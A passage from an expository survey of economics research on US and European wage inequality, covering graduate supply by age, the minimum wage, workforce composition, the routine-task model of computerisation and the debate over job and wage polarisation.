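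The difference between age groups was harder still to explain. The college premium rose sharply for men under 35 but hardly moved for older men. If computers had caused the rise, one would expect something closer to the reverse, because workers aged 40 to 54 took up computers faster between 1984 and 1989 than those aged 18 to 24. It is also hard to see why technology that made graduates' skills more valuable would have raised the premium so little for older men.

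### Fewer young graduates

David Card and Thomas Lemieux had already offered an answer to the age puzzle in *Can Falling Supply Explain the Rising Return to College for Younger Men?* (2001). The two-skill model treats a graduate of 27 and a graduate of 55 as the same kind of labour. Card and Lemieux made them imperfect substitutes, so that each age group's premium depends on its own supply of graduates as well as on the total:

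premium for an age group = technology − (1/σ) ln(H/L) − (1/σₐ) × [ln(H/L for the age group) − ln(H/L)]

Here σₐ is the elasticity of substitution between age groups, which they estimated at between 4 and 6. If σₐ is 5 and the relative supply of graduates among young workers falls 50 log points behind the relative supply in the whole workforce, the premium for young workers is 10 log points higher than the ordinary model predicts.

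The slowdown in schooling first affected the young workers of the late 1970s and early 1980s, while older workers belonged to generations in which the share of graduates was still rising. Card and Lemieux found that in Britain and Canada, as in the United States, the graduate wage premium rose for younger men and stayed fairly stable for older ones. Their model also implies that the high premium should follow these generations into middle age, which a theory based on young people's talent for computers would not predict. Steady growth in demand for graduates is enough to explain the pattern once supply varies by age, so the finding supports the older supply-and-demand model more than the computer explanation.

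### The minimum wage

Other economists attributed much of the rise in inequality to the falling real value of the minimum wage rather than to technology or supply. The federal minimum wage stayed at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990 while prices rose, and it lost about 30 log points of its real value between 1979 and 1988. A minimum wage raises wages at the 10th percentile but has very little effect on the median, so a fall in its real value should increase lower-tail inequality. This would also explain why lower-tail inequality grew in the early 1980s and then stopped growing.

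John DiNardo, Nicole Fortin and Thomas Lemieux estimated the size of this effect in *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages* (1996). They calculated what wages in 1988 would have been if the minimum had kept its 1979 value, by replacing the bottom of the 1988 distribution with the corresponding part of the 1979 one and leaving everyone above the old minimum unchanged. On this calculation, the fall in the minimum explains about a quarter of the rise in the spread of men's log wages between 1979 and 1988, and about 30 percent of the rise for women, more of whom earned close to the minimum. The decline of unions explains a further part of the rise for men. The method assumes that a higher minimum would not have put anyone out of work, which probably overstates the minimum's effect on inequality. It also assumes that a higher minimum would not have raised pay just above it, which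 understates the effect.

David Lee compared states in *Wage Inequality in the United States during the 1980s* (1999). A single federal minimum matters much more in a state where the median worker earns $6 an hour than in one where the median is $10. If the minimum's decline caused the widening, the lower tail should have spread most in low-wage states. Lee found that it had, and concluded that the minimum could account for much of the rise in lower-tail inequality, especially among women. This left little or no growth in lower-tail inequality for technology to explain.

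Later work weakened this conclusion. Lee measured both the minimum wage and the 10th percentile relative to the state's median, so any error in the median moves both measures in the same direction and makes them look more closely related than they are. David Autor, Alan Manning and Christopher Smith (2016) corrected for this and added many more years of data. They still found that the minimum wage reduces lower-tail inequality, but by much less than Lee had estimated, and they attributed most of the widening after 1980 to other causes. The minimum wage still explains a real part of the widening in the 1980s, and economists who stress institutions later used similar arguments against task-based models.

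The minimum wage cannot explain rising inequality among higher earners. In *Trends in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2008), David Autor, Lawrence Katz and Melissa Kearney pointed out that most of the growth in inequality between 1963 and 2005 took place above the median, where pay has no obvious connection with the minimum. The real minimum wage also moves closely with the gap between the 90th and 50th percentiles over time. Since it can hardly determine the pay of engineers, they took this as a warning that its close match with overall inequality may be partly a coincidence of timing.

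### An older and better educated workforce

Katz and Murphy had attributed the growing pay differences among workers of the same sex, schooling and experience to rising demand for skills that surveys do not record. In *Increasing Residual Wage Inequality* (2006), Lemieux argued that a large part of the growth in these differences came from a change in who was working.

Pay varies more among experienced and educated workers than among young workers without degrees. Suppose the variance of log wages is 0.16 among young high-school graduates and 0.30 among experienced college graduates. If the college group grows from 20 to 40 percent of the workforce, average variance within groups rises from 0.188 to 0.216, even though the variance inside each group is unchanged. The American workforce became older and better educated between 1973 and 2003. When Lemieux reweighted the later surveys to keep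 the mix of schooling and experience constant, much of the growth in within-group inequality disappeared, and most of the remaining growth occurred in the 1980s.

He also criticised the March surveys that Katz and Murphy had used, because dividing annual earnings by estimated hours adds errors that look like inequality. Inequality grew less in the monthly surveys, where hourly workers report their rate directly. Together, the two corrections left little sign of a broad and continuing rise in demand for unrecorded skills.

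Autor, Katz and Kearney replied that the changing composition of the workforce, which was becoming older and better educated, should have widened the gap between the 50th and 10th percentiles as well as the gap above the median. Instead, the lower gap stopped growing after the late 1980s and then narrowed. Correcting for composition therefore leaves more narrowing to explain. For example, if composition alone would have widened the gap by 3 log points and it actually narrowed by 2, changes in pay for given kinds of workers must have narrowed it by 5. Above the median, inequality kept growing steadily even with the same correction.

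Inequality had therefore grown in the upper half of the wage distribution and shrunk in the lower half, part of a U-shaped pattern of wage growth that neither the falling minimum wage nor the ageing workforce could produce. This also answers part of Card and DiNardo's objection, because the growth of overall inequality slowed in the 1990s only because these two trends partly offset each other. But Autor, Katz and Kearney could not resolve the problem that had surprised Autor, Katz and Krueger ten years earlier. Their two-skill equation tracks the college premium very well over four decades, but only if growth in demand for graduates slows in the early 1990s, when American firms were buying more computers than ever.

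## 2003: the idea that computers replace routine tasks

By the late 1990s, economists had repeatedly found that industries and firms with more computers also employed more college graduates, a pattern they often called skill-biased technical change. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) agreed with critics that the phrase labels the pattern without explaining what computers do that makes graduates more valuable to employers. To find out, they broke work into tasks and asked which ones a computer could carry out.

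### Rules that a programmer can write

A computer follows instructions that someone wrote beforehand. Autor and colleagues compare it with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from punched cards and needed more than 10,000 of them for one silk portrait of its inventor. Two centuries later computers were far faster, but a programmer still had to specify every step. A task therefore counts as routine if it follows explicit rules.

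A task is routine in this sense if its steps can be written down exactly, even if people find it difficult or interesting. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for most people, but it is routine because the steps are known. Driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque are easy for most adults, but they were non-routine in 2003 because nobody could write down the rules. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had made the general point in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell."

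Tasks also differ in whether they involve handling information or physical things, which gives four categories:

| Kind of task | Examples | A typical worker | Expected effect of computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cognitive | Keeping records, calculating | Bank teller | Replace many workers |
| Routine manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly | Assembly-line worker | Replace many workers |
| Non-routine cognitive | Diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing | Doctor, lawyer, manager | Make workers more productive |
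| Non-routine manual | Cleaning buildings, driving trucks | Janitor, truck driver | Little effect either way |

Computers help with non-routine cognitive work because that work uses the results of routine work. A lawyer who can search past cases in minutes can build a better argument, and a manager with up-to-date sales figures can make better decisions.

Machines had been taking over repetitive manual work since the Industrial Revolution, so the larger change from computers was in clerical work. Nineteenth-century office technology created many more jobs for clerks because people still had to process the information. Computers also increased the amount of information processing, but they could do that work themselves.

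Which tasks count as routine depends on what programmers can do at the time. Autor and colleagues wrote that flexible problem-solving did not "(yet)" lend itself to computerisation. They knew that others were developing pattern-recognition software, such as neural networks, but judged that it had played little part in the computer revolution until then.

### A falling price of computing

The model behind the table covers three of its four categories, leaving out non-routine manual work. It has one production function:

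Q = (R + C)^(1 − β) × N^β

Q is output, R is routine labour, N is non-routine labour and C is computer capital, measured by the amount of routine work it does. β lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when production relies more on non-routine work. The formula adds R and C, so computer capital is a perfect substitute for routine labour. It multiplies a term in that sum by a term in N, so more routine input, whether from people or computers, makes non-routine workers more productive.

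The only external change in the model is a fall in the price of computer capital as engineers improve the machines. No employer will pay a person more for routine work than a computer costs for the same work, so the routine wage equals the price of computer capital and falls by the same percentage. Employers respond to the lower price by using more routine input for each unit of non-routine labour. A 1 percent fall in the price raises both that ratio and the non-routine wage relative to the routine wage by 1/β percent.

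Suppose β is one half and both kinds of work pay $20 a unit. If the price of computer capital halves to $10, the routine wage also falls to $10. Employers then use four times as much routine input per unit of non-routine labour, and the non-routine wage doubles to $40.

Each worker chooses whichever kind of work pays them more. Suppose three clerks can each do one unit of routine work an hour, but only 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 units of non-routine work. At the old wages, all three earn $20 as clerks and would earn at most $12 in non-routine work. At the new wages, clerks earn $10. The first clerk switches to non-routine work and earns $24. The second also switches, but earns only $12. The third would earn $8 in non-routine work, so stays a clerk. Fewer people now do routine work even though the economy uses much more of it, because computers supply the entire increase.

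In the two-skill model, better technology for graduates also raises everyone else's pay, but here two of the three clerks lose. A worker with the right abilities gains regardless of schooling. To connect the model to the college premium, Autor and colleagues had to assume that graduates have a comparative advantage in non-routine tasks, meaning they are relatively more productive in those than in routine ones. The model assumes perfect substitution for simplicity, but the argument requires only that computers replace routine labour more easily than non-routine labour. Acemoglu and Autor later built a more general model with many tasks.

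All employers face the same price of computer capital, so national data provide only one history for testing the model. Autor and colleagues compared industries instead. An industry that relies heavily on routine work saves more from cheap computers, so it should buy more of them. Across 140 industries, one whose share of routine tasks was 10 percentage points higher in 1960 ranked about 19 percentiles higher in computer use in 1997, and the share of its workers who used a computer was roughly 13 percentage points higher. The 1960 routine share explained only a tenth of the variation in computer use, but it is striking that a measure from before the computer era predicts it at all.

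### Scoring jobs by their tasks

The Census records people's occupations but not the tasks they do, so Autor and colleagues took task measures from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a Department of Labor handbook first published in 1939 to help employment offices place job-seekers. Government examiners visited workplaces and rated more than 12,000 jobs on 44 characteristics, such as training time, physical demands and aptitudes. Autor and colleagues chose one characteristic to represent each kind of task, treating analytic and interactive non-routine cognitive tasks separately. They averaged the scores within each of about 450 broader occupations and assigned them to workers aged 18 to 64 in the Census and Current Population Survey from 1960 to 1998.

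The task scores have no natural unit, so Autor, Levy and Murnane converted them to percentiles of the 1960 workforce, which makes the 1960 average 50. An average of 60 in a later year means that the typical job that year involved more of that task than about 60 percent of jobs did in 1960.

| Kind of task | Characteristic used to measure it | Change, 1970–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | Mathematics required | +6.8 |
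| Non-routine interactive | Responsibility for direction, control and planning | +11.5 |
| Routine cognitive | Work to set limits, tolerances or standards | −8.7 |
| Routine manual | Finger dexterity | −4.3 |
| Non-routine manual | Coordination of eye, hand and foot | −4.9 |

These figures are approximate. The series switches from one survey to the other in 1980, when the two surveys' averages differed by as much as two points. Still, both kinds of routine work had grown in the 1960s, so their later decline was a reversal.

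Most of the change happened among women. Their average score for routine cognitive work fell from 58 to 42 between 1970 and 1998, while men's fell from 51 to 47. Their score for interactive work rose from 28 to 60, while men's rose from 61 to 64. Many women moved into management and the professions in those years, possibly for reasons other than computers. Autor and colleagues ran their main tests separately for each sex and got similar results. Among women, however, the link between computers and interactive work was not statistically significant, which makes the largest shift in the data one of the hardest to attribute to computers.

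### Shifts within industries, education groups and occupations

Routine work declined mostly within industries, rather than because industries that used a lot of it shrank, and the decline sped up. Within industries, routine cognitive work grew by 1.1 points in the 1960s and then fell by 0.5 points in the 1970s, by 2.1 in the 1980s and at a rate of 3.6 points a decade from 1990 to 1998. Routine manual work was still growing in the 1970s and declined only after 1980.

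The industries where computer use spread fastest moved furthest from routine to non-routine work. In the 1990s, an industry whose computer use grew by 10 percentage points more than another's cut its routine cognitive work by 1.8 points more. By the same estimate, an industry with no growth in computer use would have seen almost no decline. Total investment in machinery and buildings explained little of the shift once Autor and colleagues included investment in computers, so the shift was not just an effect of industries being richer or more mechanised.

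As a check, they repeated the test for the 1960s, when few workplaces had computers. If the same industries had already been moving away from routine work, computers could hardly be the cause. They found no statistically significant relationship. This is reassuring for the routine measures, whose 1960s estimates were much smaller than those for the 1970s or had the opposite sign. It is less reassuring for analytic work, because the 1960s estimate was about four-fifths as large as the 1970s one and the data were too noisy to tell the two apart. Some industries may have been increasing their analytic work before they had computers.

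Autor and colleagues also looked at changes among workers with the same schooling, because firms that bought computers might have hired more graduates, who do less routine work. Among workers with only a high-school diploma, routine cognitive work fell by 4 points a decade between 1980 and 1998 and interactive work rose by almost as much. Both changes were larger in industries that adopted computers faster. Changes among workers with the same education accounted for 92 percent of the computer-related decline in routine cognitive work. For analytic work the share was only 24 percent, and the main change was that employers hired more educated people.

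Tasks also changed within occupations. In 1976 the Department of Labor's careers handbook described secretaries as people who type, take shorthand and deal with callers. By 2000 its description included training new staff and doing research on the internet. To test whether such changes were general, Autor and colleagues compared the 1977 and 1991 editions of the *Dictionary*. In occupations where computer use grew faster, routine cognitive scores fell more, and analytic and interactive scores rose relative to other occupations. Changes in finger dexterity scores showed no relationship with the growth in computer use.

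### The share of demand for graduates

Autor and colleagues then estimated how much of the rising demand for college workers these changes could explain. They first measured how the college share of employment varied with task scores across industries and occupations in the early 1980s, and then applied that relationship to the changes in the scores. For comparison, they used the two-skill model with an elasticity of substitution of 1.4 to calculate how fast demand had grown in total. The figures are in log points a year:

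| | 1970–1998, tasks within occupations held fixed | 1980–1998, including changes within occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Total growth in relative demand for college workers | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Explained by the task changes in the data | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Explained by the task changes predicted from computers | 0.8 | 2.3 |

The paper's best-known result is that computers' effect on tasks explains 60 percent of the growth in demand for college labour. This figure (2.3 divided by 3.8) applies to 1980–1998, although the abstract gives it for 1970–1998. Over the longer period, the share is 20 to 25 percent. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2001), the working-paper version, put the share explained by task changes at 30 to 40 percent.

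The 60 percent also depends on a prediction that the data only partly support. Oddly, the calculation attributes more growth in demand to computers (2.3) than to all the task changes in the data (1.5). The difference comes from changes within occupations. Occupations with more computers became more analytic relative to others, so the equations predict a rise in analytic work, but the examiners' scores for analytic work within occupations fell slightly on average. The predicted changes within occupations add 0.9 log points a year to demand for graduates, while the recorded changes add nothing. Other forces may have cancelled out the effect of computers, but the calculation cannot show that. It also assumes that computers caused the changes in tasks, which is why Autor and colleagues called it "primarily illustrative".

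The calculation does not explain why growth in demand for graduates slowed in the 1990s, because the task changes in the data imply that this growth rose slightly, from 1.3 log points a year in the 1980s to 1.4 in the 1990s.

### What counts as routine

These results all depend on how well a few scores capture routine work. Finger dexterity is a physical ability, and a high score does not show whether anyone could write rules for the job. The examiners' examples include packing eggs and attaching hands to watches, but surgeons need finger dexterity too. On the scale for eye, hand and foot coordination, bus drivers are at the same level as people who look after beef cattle, and airline pilots are at the same level as people who prune trees.

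Another researcher could reasonably choose different scores, and the choice affects the results. When Autor and colleagues combined several related characteristics for each kind of task, the broad pattern held, but the link between computers and routine cognitive work was statistically significant only in the 1990s. The link with interactive work was now also significant in the 1960s, before computers could have had much effect.

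The scores are also averages by occupation and sex, so a secretary who organises conferences gets the same score as a secretary of the same sex who types all day. Most of the analysis uses the 1977 scores for every year from 1960 to 1998, so it captures people moving between occupations but not changes in the work within each occupation.

The government revised the *Dictionary* only four times in about sixty years. For the 1991 edition, examiners reassessed occupations covering 73 percent of employment, which they chose partly because they expected the work to have changed. Autor and colleagues treated the rest as unchanged, which probably understates the total shift. The *Dictionary* also covered service jobs thinly, a particular problem for studying low-paid work.

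Autor and colleagues judged O*NET, the online database that replaced the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, unsuitable for comparisons over time. Consoli, Marin and colleagues, in *Routinization, within-occupation task changes and long-run employment dynamics*, combined the two sources to cover 1980 to 2010 and attributed a third of the decline in routine work to changes within occupations. In the 2003 paper, that share is almost two-fifths for routine cognitive work. The estimates are fairly close, and both suggest that a study that gives each occupation fixed task scores misses a large part of the decline.

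Fixed scores can also hide differences between occupations that start out alike. *The Role of Within-Occupation Task Changes in Wage Development* (IZA, 2022) followed German workers over 25 years. Among occupations that began as routine, it found substantial wage penalties in those that stayed routine and stable or rising pay in those that became less routine. Researchers who label both groups "routine" by their starting scores will see only the average of the two.

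### Asking the workers

West Germany had better data, because government surveys had asked employees since 1979 which activities they performed at work. *Technical Change, Job Tasks, and Rising Educational Demands* (Spitz-Oener, 2006) used the answers to measure tasks for each person instead of each occupation. It counted calculating, bookkeeping and measuring as routine cognitive tasks, and operating or equipping machines as routine manual ones. The American measure of routine manual work was finger dexterity, so a machine operator whose job requires little dexterity would score high on the German measure and low on the American one.

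Spitz-Oener found that occupations required more complex skills than in 1979, with the greatest change in occupations that computerised quickly. Spitz-Oener's 2004 working paper, *Are Skill Requirements in the Workplace Rising?*, also found that computers were associated with less routine work and more analytic and interactive work among people in the same occupation with the same education, and among people of similar age. Together with the American results, this is good evidence that the pattern does not depend on one country's handbook or one choice of scores.

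The estimated size of the effect is less stable. Spitz-Oener's published article attributes about 36 percent of the rise in educational requirements to changing tasks within occupations, while the working paper attributes around 50 percent. Workers' own reports are also imperfect because the surveys asked whether people performed an activity, not for how long, so ten minutes of bookkeeping a day counts as much as eight hours.

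### Cleaners and truck drivers

Autor and colleagues wanted to explain demand for college graduates, and they did not predict that low-paid jobs would grow. Their model makes no prediction about non-routine manual work, so they left it out of their industry tests. This kind of work declined in every decade of their data, though the decline slowed from 2.6 points in the 1980s to 0.6 points a decade after 1990. They did not treat this as evidence for or against their theory.

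Clerks in the model can stay in routine work or move into analytic and interactive work, but they cannot become cleaners or care workers, though real clerks might. Autor and colleagues also did not rank occupations by pay, which would have shown that routine jobs were mostly in the middle of the pay range.

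## From 2003: the finding that jobs and wages polarised

Goos and Manning (2003), in *Lousy and lovely jobs*, ranked British occupations by pay to compare two theories. If new technology simply raises demand for skill, the worst-paid jobs should shrink fastest. If computers replace routine work, the losses should fall mainly on clerks and machine operators, while the worst-paid jobs, many of them non-routine manual work, should hold up. They found that the best-paid and worst-paid occupations had both increased their share of employment since 1975, at the expense of those in between.

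They were not quite the first to notice a shrinking middle. In *Changes in Unemployment and Wage Inequality* (1999), Daron Acemoglu had found American employment moving out of middling jobs and into good and bad ones. Acemoglu explained this by the supply and relative productivity of skilled workers, not by routine work. When skilled workers are scarce, employers do best to create middling jobs that anyone can fill. Once skilled workers are common enough, or productive enough relative to others, employers do better to create good jobs for them alone and worse jobs for the rest. In 2003, the sociologists Erik Olin Wright and Rachel Dwyer also reported polarised job growth in the United States.

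### Ranking jobs by what they used to pay

The usual method is to rank occupations by average pay in a starting year, cut the ranking into groups with equal numbers of workers, and see how each group's share of employment changes. Suppose an economy has 100 workers in five occupations and later grows to 120:

| Occupation | Hourly pay at the start | Workers at the start | Workers later | Change in share (points) |
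|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaners | $9 | 20 | 26 | +1.7 |
| Assemblers | $13 | 20 | 20 | −3.3 |
| Clerks | $15 | 20 | 19 | −4.2 |
| Technicians | $22 | 20 | 25 | +0.8 |
| Lawyers | $40 | 20 | 30 | +5.0 |

In this example, jobs have polarised although only one clerk's job has disappeared and there are as many assemblers as before. Researchers have to keep the pay ranking of jobs fixed, because if they regrouped the workers every year, each fifth would always contain 20 percent of them. With a fixed ranking, however, cleaners would still count as the bottom fifth even if their pay had since doubled. Growth at the bottom therefore means that more people hold jobs that used to pay badly.

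American studies use over 300 occupations and usually cut the ranking into 100 groups, each with 1 percent of workers. Hunt and Nunn (2019), in *Is Employment Polarization Informative about Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?*, had to spread large occupations such as secretaries over as many as four groups. Researchers then draw a smooth curve through the 100 points. In the best-known charts, each point on the curve depends on the nearest three-quarters of the groups, so the curve's broad shape is more reliable than any particular bend.

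Goos and Manning also worked out how much the change in jobs had contributed to British wage inequality. They kept the spread of wages within each occupation fixed, changed only the number of people in each one, and recalculated the distribution. In the 2007 version of their study, the change in jobs accounted for half of the rise in upper-tail inequality and a third of the rise in lower-tail inequality.

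Growth in low-wage jobs tends to pull down the 10th percentile of wages, so job polarisation widens the gap between the median and the bottom unless something offsets it. For wages to polarise too, pay in low-wage jobs has to rise faster than pay in middle-wage jobs even as low-wage employment grows.

### American jobs from 1979 to 2007

Autor, Katz and Kearney (2006), in *The Polarization of the U.S. Labor Market*, took the word "polarization" from Goos and Manning and applied it to the United States. In the 1980s, the better an occupation paid, the faster its employment grew. In the 1990s, employment grew fastest in the lowest-paid and highest-paid occupations. This change came soon after lower-tail inequality stopped growing in the late 1980s.

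Acemoglu and Autor later put the shift in jobs into four broad groups. The figures are percentages of total employment:

| Occupations | 1979 | 2007 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, managerial and technical | 25.1 | 34.0 | +8.9 |
| Clerical and sales | 27.9 | 25.7 | −2.2 |
| Production and operative | 32.8 | 22.3 | −10.5 |
| Service | 14.2 | 18.0 | +3.8 |

The two middle groups together fell from 60.7 to 48.0 percent of American employment. About 70 percent of that lost share went to professional, managerial and technical jobs, and the other 30 percent to service jobs. Many of the people in professional jobs in 2007 were still at school in 1979, so these figures do not mean that 70 percent of displaced machine operators became managers.

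Production jobs account for more than four-fifths of the decline. Clerical and sales jobs lost little, although Autor, Levy and Murnane thought that computers had changed clerical work most. But this group also includes salespeople, and the three had classed selling as non-routine.

A shrinking share of production workers might only mean that factories were closing while hospitals and schools expanded. Acemoglu and Autor checked this by splitting each occupation's change into a part between industries and a part within them, as Autor, Katz and Krueger had done for college graduates:

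change in an occupation's share = Σ (change in each industry's size × the occupation's average share within it) + Σ (change in the occupation's share within each industry × the industry's average size)

For example, suppose banks and hospitals each employ half of all workers, and clerks make up 60 percent of bank staff and 20 percent of hospital staff. Clerks are then 40 percent of the workforce. Later, banks shrink to 40 percent of employment and hospitals grow to 60 percent, while clerks fall to 50 percent of bank staff and 15 percent of hospital staff. Clerks are now 29 percent of the workforce, a fall of 11 points. The shrinking of banks relative to hospitals accounts for 3.75 of those points, and the shift away from clerks within both industries accounts for the other 7.25.

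In the American data, too, most of the change happened within industries. This is evidence against imports as the main cause, as it was for the growth in demand for graduates. But it does not show that computers were the cause, because a firm that moves its bookkeeping abroad also cuts the share of clerks within its industry.

### When wages polarised too

To see how wages changed across the distribution, Acemoglu and Autor compared the wage at each percentile in one year with the wage at the same percentile in a later year. The comparison does not track individual workers. A worker at the 10th percentile in 1988 may have retired or been much better paid by 2008.

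Between 1974 and 1988, wages grew faster at higher percentiles of the wage distribution. Between 1988 and 2008, they grew faster at the bottom and the top than in the middle, a U-shaped pattern that the two-skill model cannot produce.

The twenty-year U in wage growth, however, combines two different periods. It was strongest up to 1999. From 1999 to 2007, wages grew at about the same rate across the lower seven deciles, and only wages above the 70th percentile pulled away. Low-wage jobs kept growing. American jobs and wages therefore polarised together for about one decade, after which only jobs did. This makes it harder to explain both with a single cause, and the argument for one rests mostly on the 1990s.

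In *Has the Canadian Labour Market Polarized?*, Green and Sand (2013) found that since 1981 Canadian employment had grown faster in high-paid and low-paid occupations than in middle-paid ones. But until 2005, pay grew fastest in high-paid occupations and slowest in low-paid ones, so wages became more unequal without polarising. Some wage polarisation appeared after 2005, but only in parts of the country, and they connected it more with the natural resources boom than with technology. In their comparison, only the United States had wage polarisation in the 1990s.

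Even the American result depends on which jobs and years a researcher includes. Most studies leave out farm work, which was low-paid and still shrinking, and this makes employment in low-paid jobs look stronger. Cerina, Moro and Rendall, in *A Note on Employment and Wage Polarization in the US*, found that leaving out farm occupations increased the measured polarisation of jobs, changed its timing and made wage polarisation appear. They also found that about the same degree of job polarisation could occur with or without wage polarisation, depending on the years chosen. There is a case for leaving farms out, since their long decline began well before computers, but measuring change across the whole workforce requires including them.

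### Sixteen countries, or four

Goos and Manning, joined by Anna Salomons, extended the British result to 16 Western European countries in *Job Polarization in Europe* (2009) and *Explaining Job Polarization* (2014). In the later paper they divided 21 occupations by average pay into eight high-paid, nine middle-paid and four low-paid ones. Between 1993 and 2010, the middle-paid share of all hours worked fell from 46.8 to 37.5 percent, while the high-paid share rose from 31.7 to 37.3 percent and the low-paid share from 21.6 to 25.2 percent. The middle-paid share fell in every country, including those with strong unions and high minimum wages, which suggests a common cause. Goos, Manning and Salomons tested two possible causes, how routine the work was and how easily it could be moved abroad, and found that the first explained far more.

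In *Has ICT Polarized Skill Demand?* (2014), Guy Michaels, Ashwini Natraj and John Van Reenen grouped workers by education instead of occupation. They measured the shares of each industry's wage bill that went to workers with high, middle and low levels of education in 11 rich countries between 1980 and 2004. Industries that invested faster in information and communication technology shifted their wage spending from middle-educated to highly educated workers, with little effect on the least educated. By their estimate, the technology explains up to a quarter of the growth in demand for highly educated workers. Because they did not classify jobs, changes in occupational codes cannot have produced the result. The weakness is that middle-educated workers are not always middle-paid. In Germany and Austria, for example, they have often completed a long apprenticeship and earn a good wage.

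Several European sociologists doubt that jobs polarised at all. Oesch and Piccitto (2019), in *The Polarization Myth*, studied Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom from 1992 to 2015 (Sweden from 1997). They objected to the three broad groups in the earlier European work because the groups were very uneven in size and omitted farm workers. They also saw no reason to treat waiters and shop assistants as less skilled than machine operators, since the international classification of occupations puts them at the same skill level. They instead sorted occupations into five equal groups, ranking them in turn by pay, workers' education, prestige and job satisfaction.

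On nearly every ranking, the top fifth of occupations grew from 20 percent of employment to about 30 percent, and each of the bottom three fifths lost roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. Sociologists call this pattern upgrading. In Britain, jobs polarised when ranked by pay but upgraded when ranked by the other three measures. A few occupations account for this difference. Care workers, whose numbers grew quickly, were in the bottom fifth by pay but the second fifth by education. Clerks who keep stock and transport records, whose numbers fell, were in the second fifth by pay but the bottom fifth by education.

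Goos and Manning can reasonably defend ranking service workers below machine operators, because service workers earn less and the claim they were testing concerned pay. Oesch and Piccitto themselves explain why pay and skill differ here. Assembly work often needs little schooling, but strong unions and expensive machinery have kept its wages in the middle. If so, many of the jobs that disappeared were both middle-paid and low-skilled, and their loss looks like polarisation when jobs are ranked by pay and upgrading when they are ranked by skill.

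Oesch and Piccitto's other figures leave a real disagreement about the bottom. These are shares of total employment, in percent, at the beginning and end of their period:

| | Managers | Production workers | Office clerks | Service workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 13 → 24 | 32 → 21 | 14 → 13 | 15 → 10 |
| Spain | 4 → 15 | 31 → 20 | 12 → 9 | 21 → 21 |
| Sweden | 14 → 23 | 20 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 21 → 20 |
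| United Kingdom | 18 → 27 | 21 → 12 | 16 → 10 | 15 → 16 |

Production workers and clerks lost ground everywhere, as the routine-task account predicts. But the number of service workers, such as waiters and nursing assistants, barely grew, and polarisation in the strict sense requires that growth. Oesch and Piccitto argue that it depends on a supply of people willing to take the jobs. They point to Eastern European immigration to Britain, and to the United States in the 1990s, where Hispanic immigrants filled two-thirds of the new jobs in the bottom tier.

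Their sample excludes people who work fewer than 20 hours a week, and many low-paid service jobs are part-time. Including jobs of eight hours or more did not change the result for Germany, but they report no such check for the other three countries. The occupational codes were also revised during their last period, 2008 to 2015. They recoded the data in both directions and found upgrading each time, at least when they ranked jobs by education.

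Oesch and Rodríguez Menés (2011), in *Upgrading or polarization?*, had already reported elements of both patterns. They found massive upgrading in Britain, Germany, Spain and Switzerland between 1990 and 2008, driven by managers and professionals, while clerks and production workers declined relative to the service jobs beneath them. Except for Germany, these results are close to those in the 2019 table. The debate has since moved on to regions and cities, where Oesch, Morris and Westenberger (2025) report that findings also diverge between upgrading and polarisation.

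### Low-wage jobs and low-wage workers

Jennifer Hunt and Ryan Nunn made the most thorough attack on the American finding. They first argued that an occupation's average pay is a poor guide to what its workers earn. Of 330 occupations in 1983, only three had average wages at or below the 10th percentile of individual wages. Only half of the workers in the bottom hundredth of the occupational ranking were among the lowest-paid tenth of all workers. Middle-ranked occupations also had few middle-paid workers. No group in the ranking had more than 17 percent of its workers earning between the 40th and 50th percentiles, compared with the 10 percent that random assignment would produce. Between 1973 and 2018, 86 percent of the rise in wage inequality occurred within occupations, and studies of shifts between occupations cannot detect that part.

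So they sorted workers by their own wages, dividing the workers of 1979 into four equal groups with boundaries at $11.71, $17.05 and $25.25 an hour in 2018 dollars. They kept those boundaries for every year from 1973 to 2018. Between 1979 and 2018, the top group grew from 25 to 35 percent of workers, while the bottom group fell from 25 to 18 percent after peaking at 30 percent in the mid-1980s. The middle two groups also shrank, but on balance their workers moved up.

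Women moved steadily upwards until about 2003, while men moved down in the 1980s, recovered part of the loss between 1992 and 2003, and then hardly moved. Neither pattern is polarisation, though among women the top and bottom groups both grew between 2003 and 2012.

With fixed boundaries, a 10 percent rise in every wage after inflation moves people out of the bottom group even though nobody's relative position has changed. Hunt and Nunn therefore also measured each wage's distance from the median. Between 1973 and 2018, wages above the median moved well away from it, while those below stayed at about the same distance. They also estimated that if the workforce had become no older and no better educated after 1979, the bottom group would have grown considerably and the upper two would have shrunk, which looks more like a general decline than polarisation.

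None of this rules out job polarisation, because pay within low-wage occupations can rise while those occupations expand. In the early 1970s nearly 70 percent of the people in the lowest-paid occupations were in the bottom wage group, and by 2018 only half were. Hunt and Nunn's measure is better for studying living standards, but the routine-task account makes predictions about the work itself, so testing it requires counting occupations.

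Their second and more damaging criticism concerns the count of occupations. The Census Bureau redefined its occupational codes in 2000, and the Current Population Survey recorded jobs under both the old and new codes from 2000 to 2002. Hunt and Nunn could therefore classify the same workers both ways, and they found that the new codes put more of them into low-wage occupations. The best-known American charts compare 1989 under the old codes with 1999 under the new ones. Hunt and Nunn reproduced the strong growth in low-wage jobs when they mixed the codes in the same way, but most of it disappeared when they used only the old codes.

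After these corrections, the lowest-paid occupations kept a steady share of employment until about 2002. Their share then rose until about 2012 and has since lost most of that gain. Since computers and rising inequality both came long before 2002, Hunt and Nunn concluded that computers could not explain both polarised jobs and unequal wages. Lefter and Sand (2011), in *Job Polarization in the U.S.*, had already used two other methods to make the codes consistent and found that the occupational shifts of the 1980s were very similar to those of the 1990s. This removes the contrast between the decades that Autor, Katz and Kearney had relied on.

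The correction weakens the original finding less than Hunt and Nunn's conclusion suggests. Their preferred curve for the 1990s still shows slight growth at the bottom. They also agree that high-wage occupations were growing and middle-wage ones shrinking all along, so the dispute is over whether low-wage occupations grew before 2002 or held steady. Some economists define polarisation as the middle doing worse than both ends, and by that definition American jobs polarised well before 2002. Hunt and Nunn read the theory more strictly, as implying that the share of low-wage jobs should rise if displaced clerks move into cleaning and care work.

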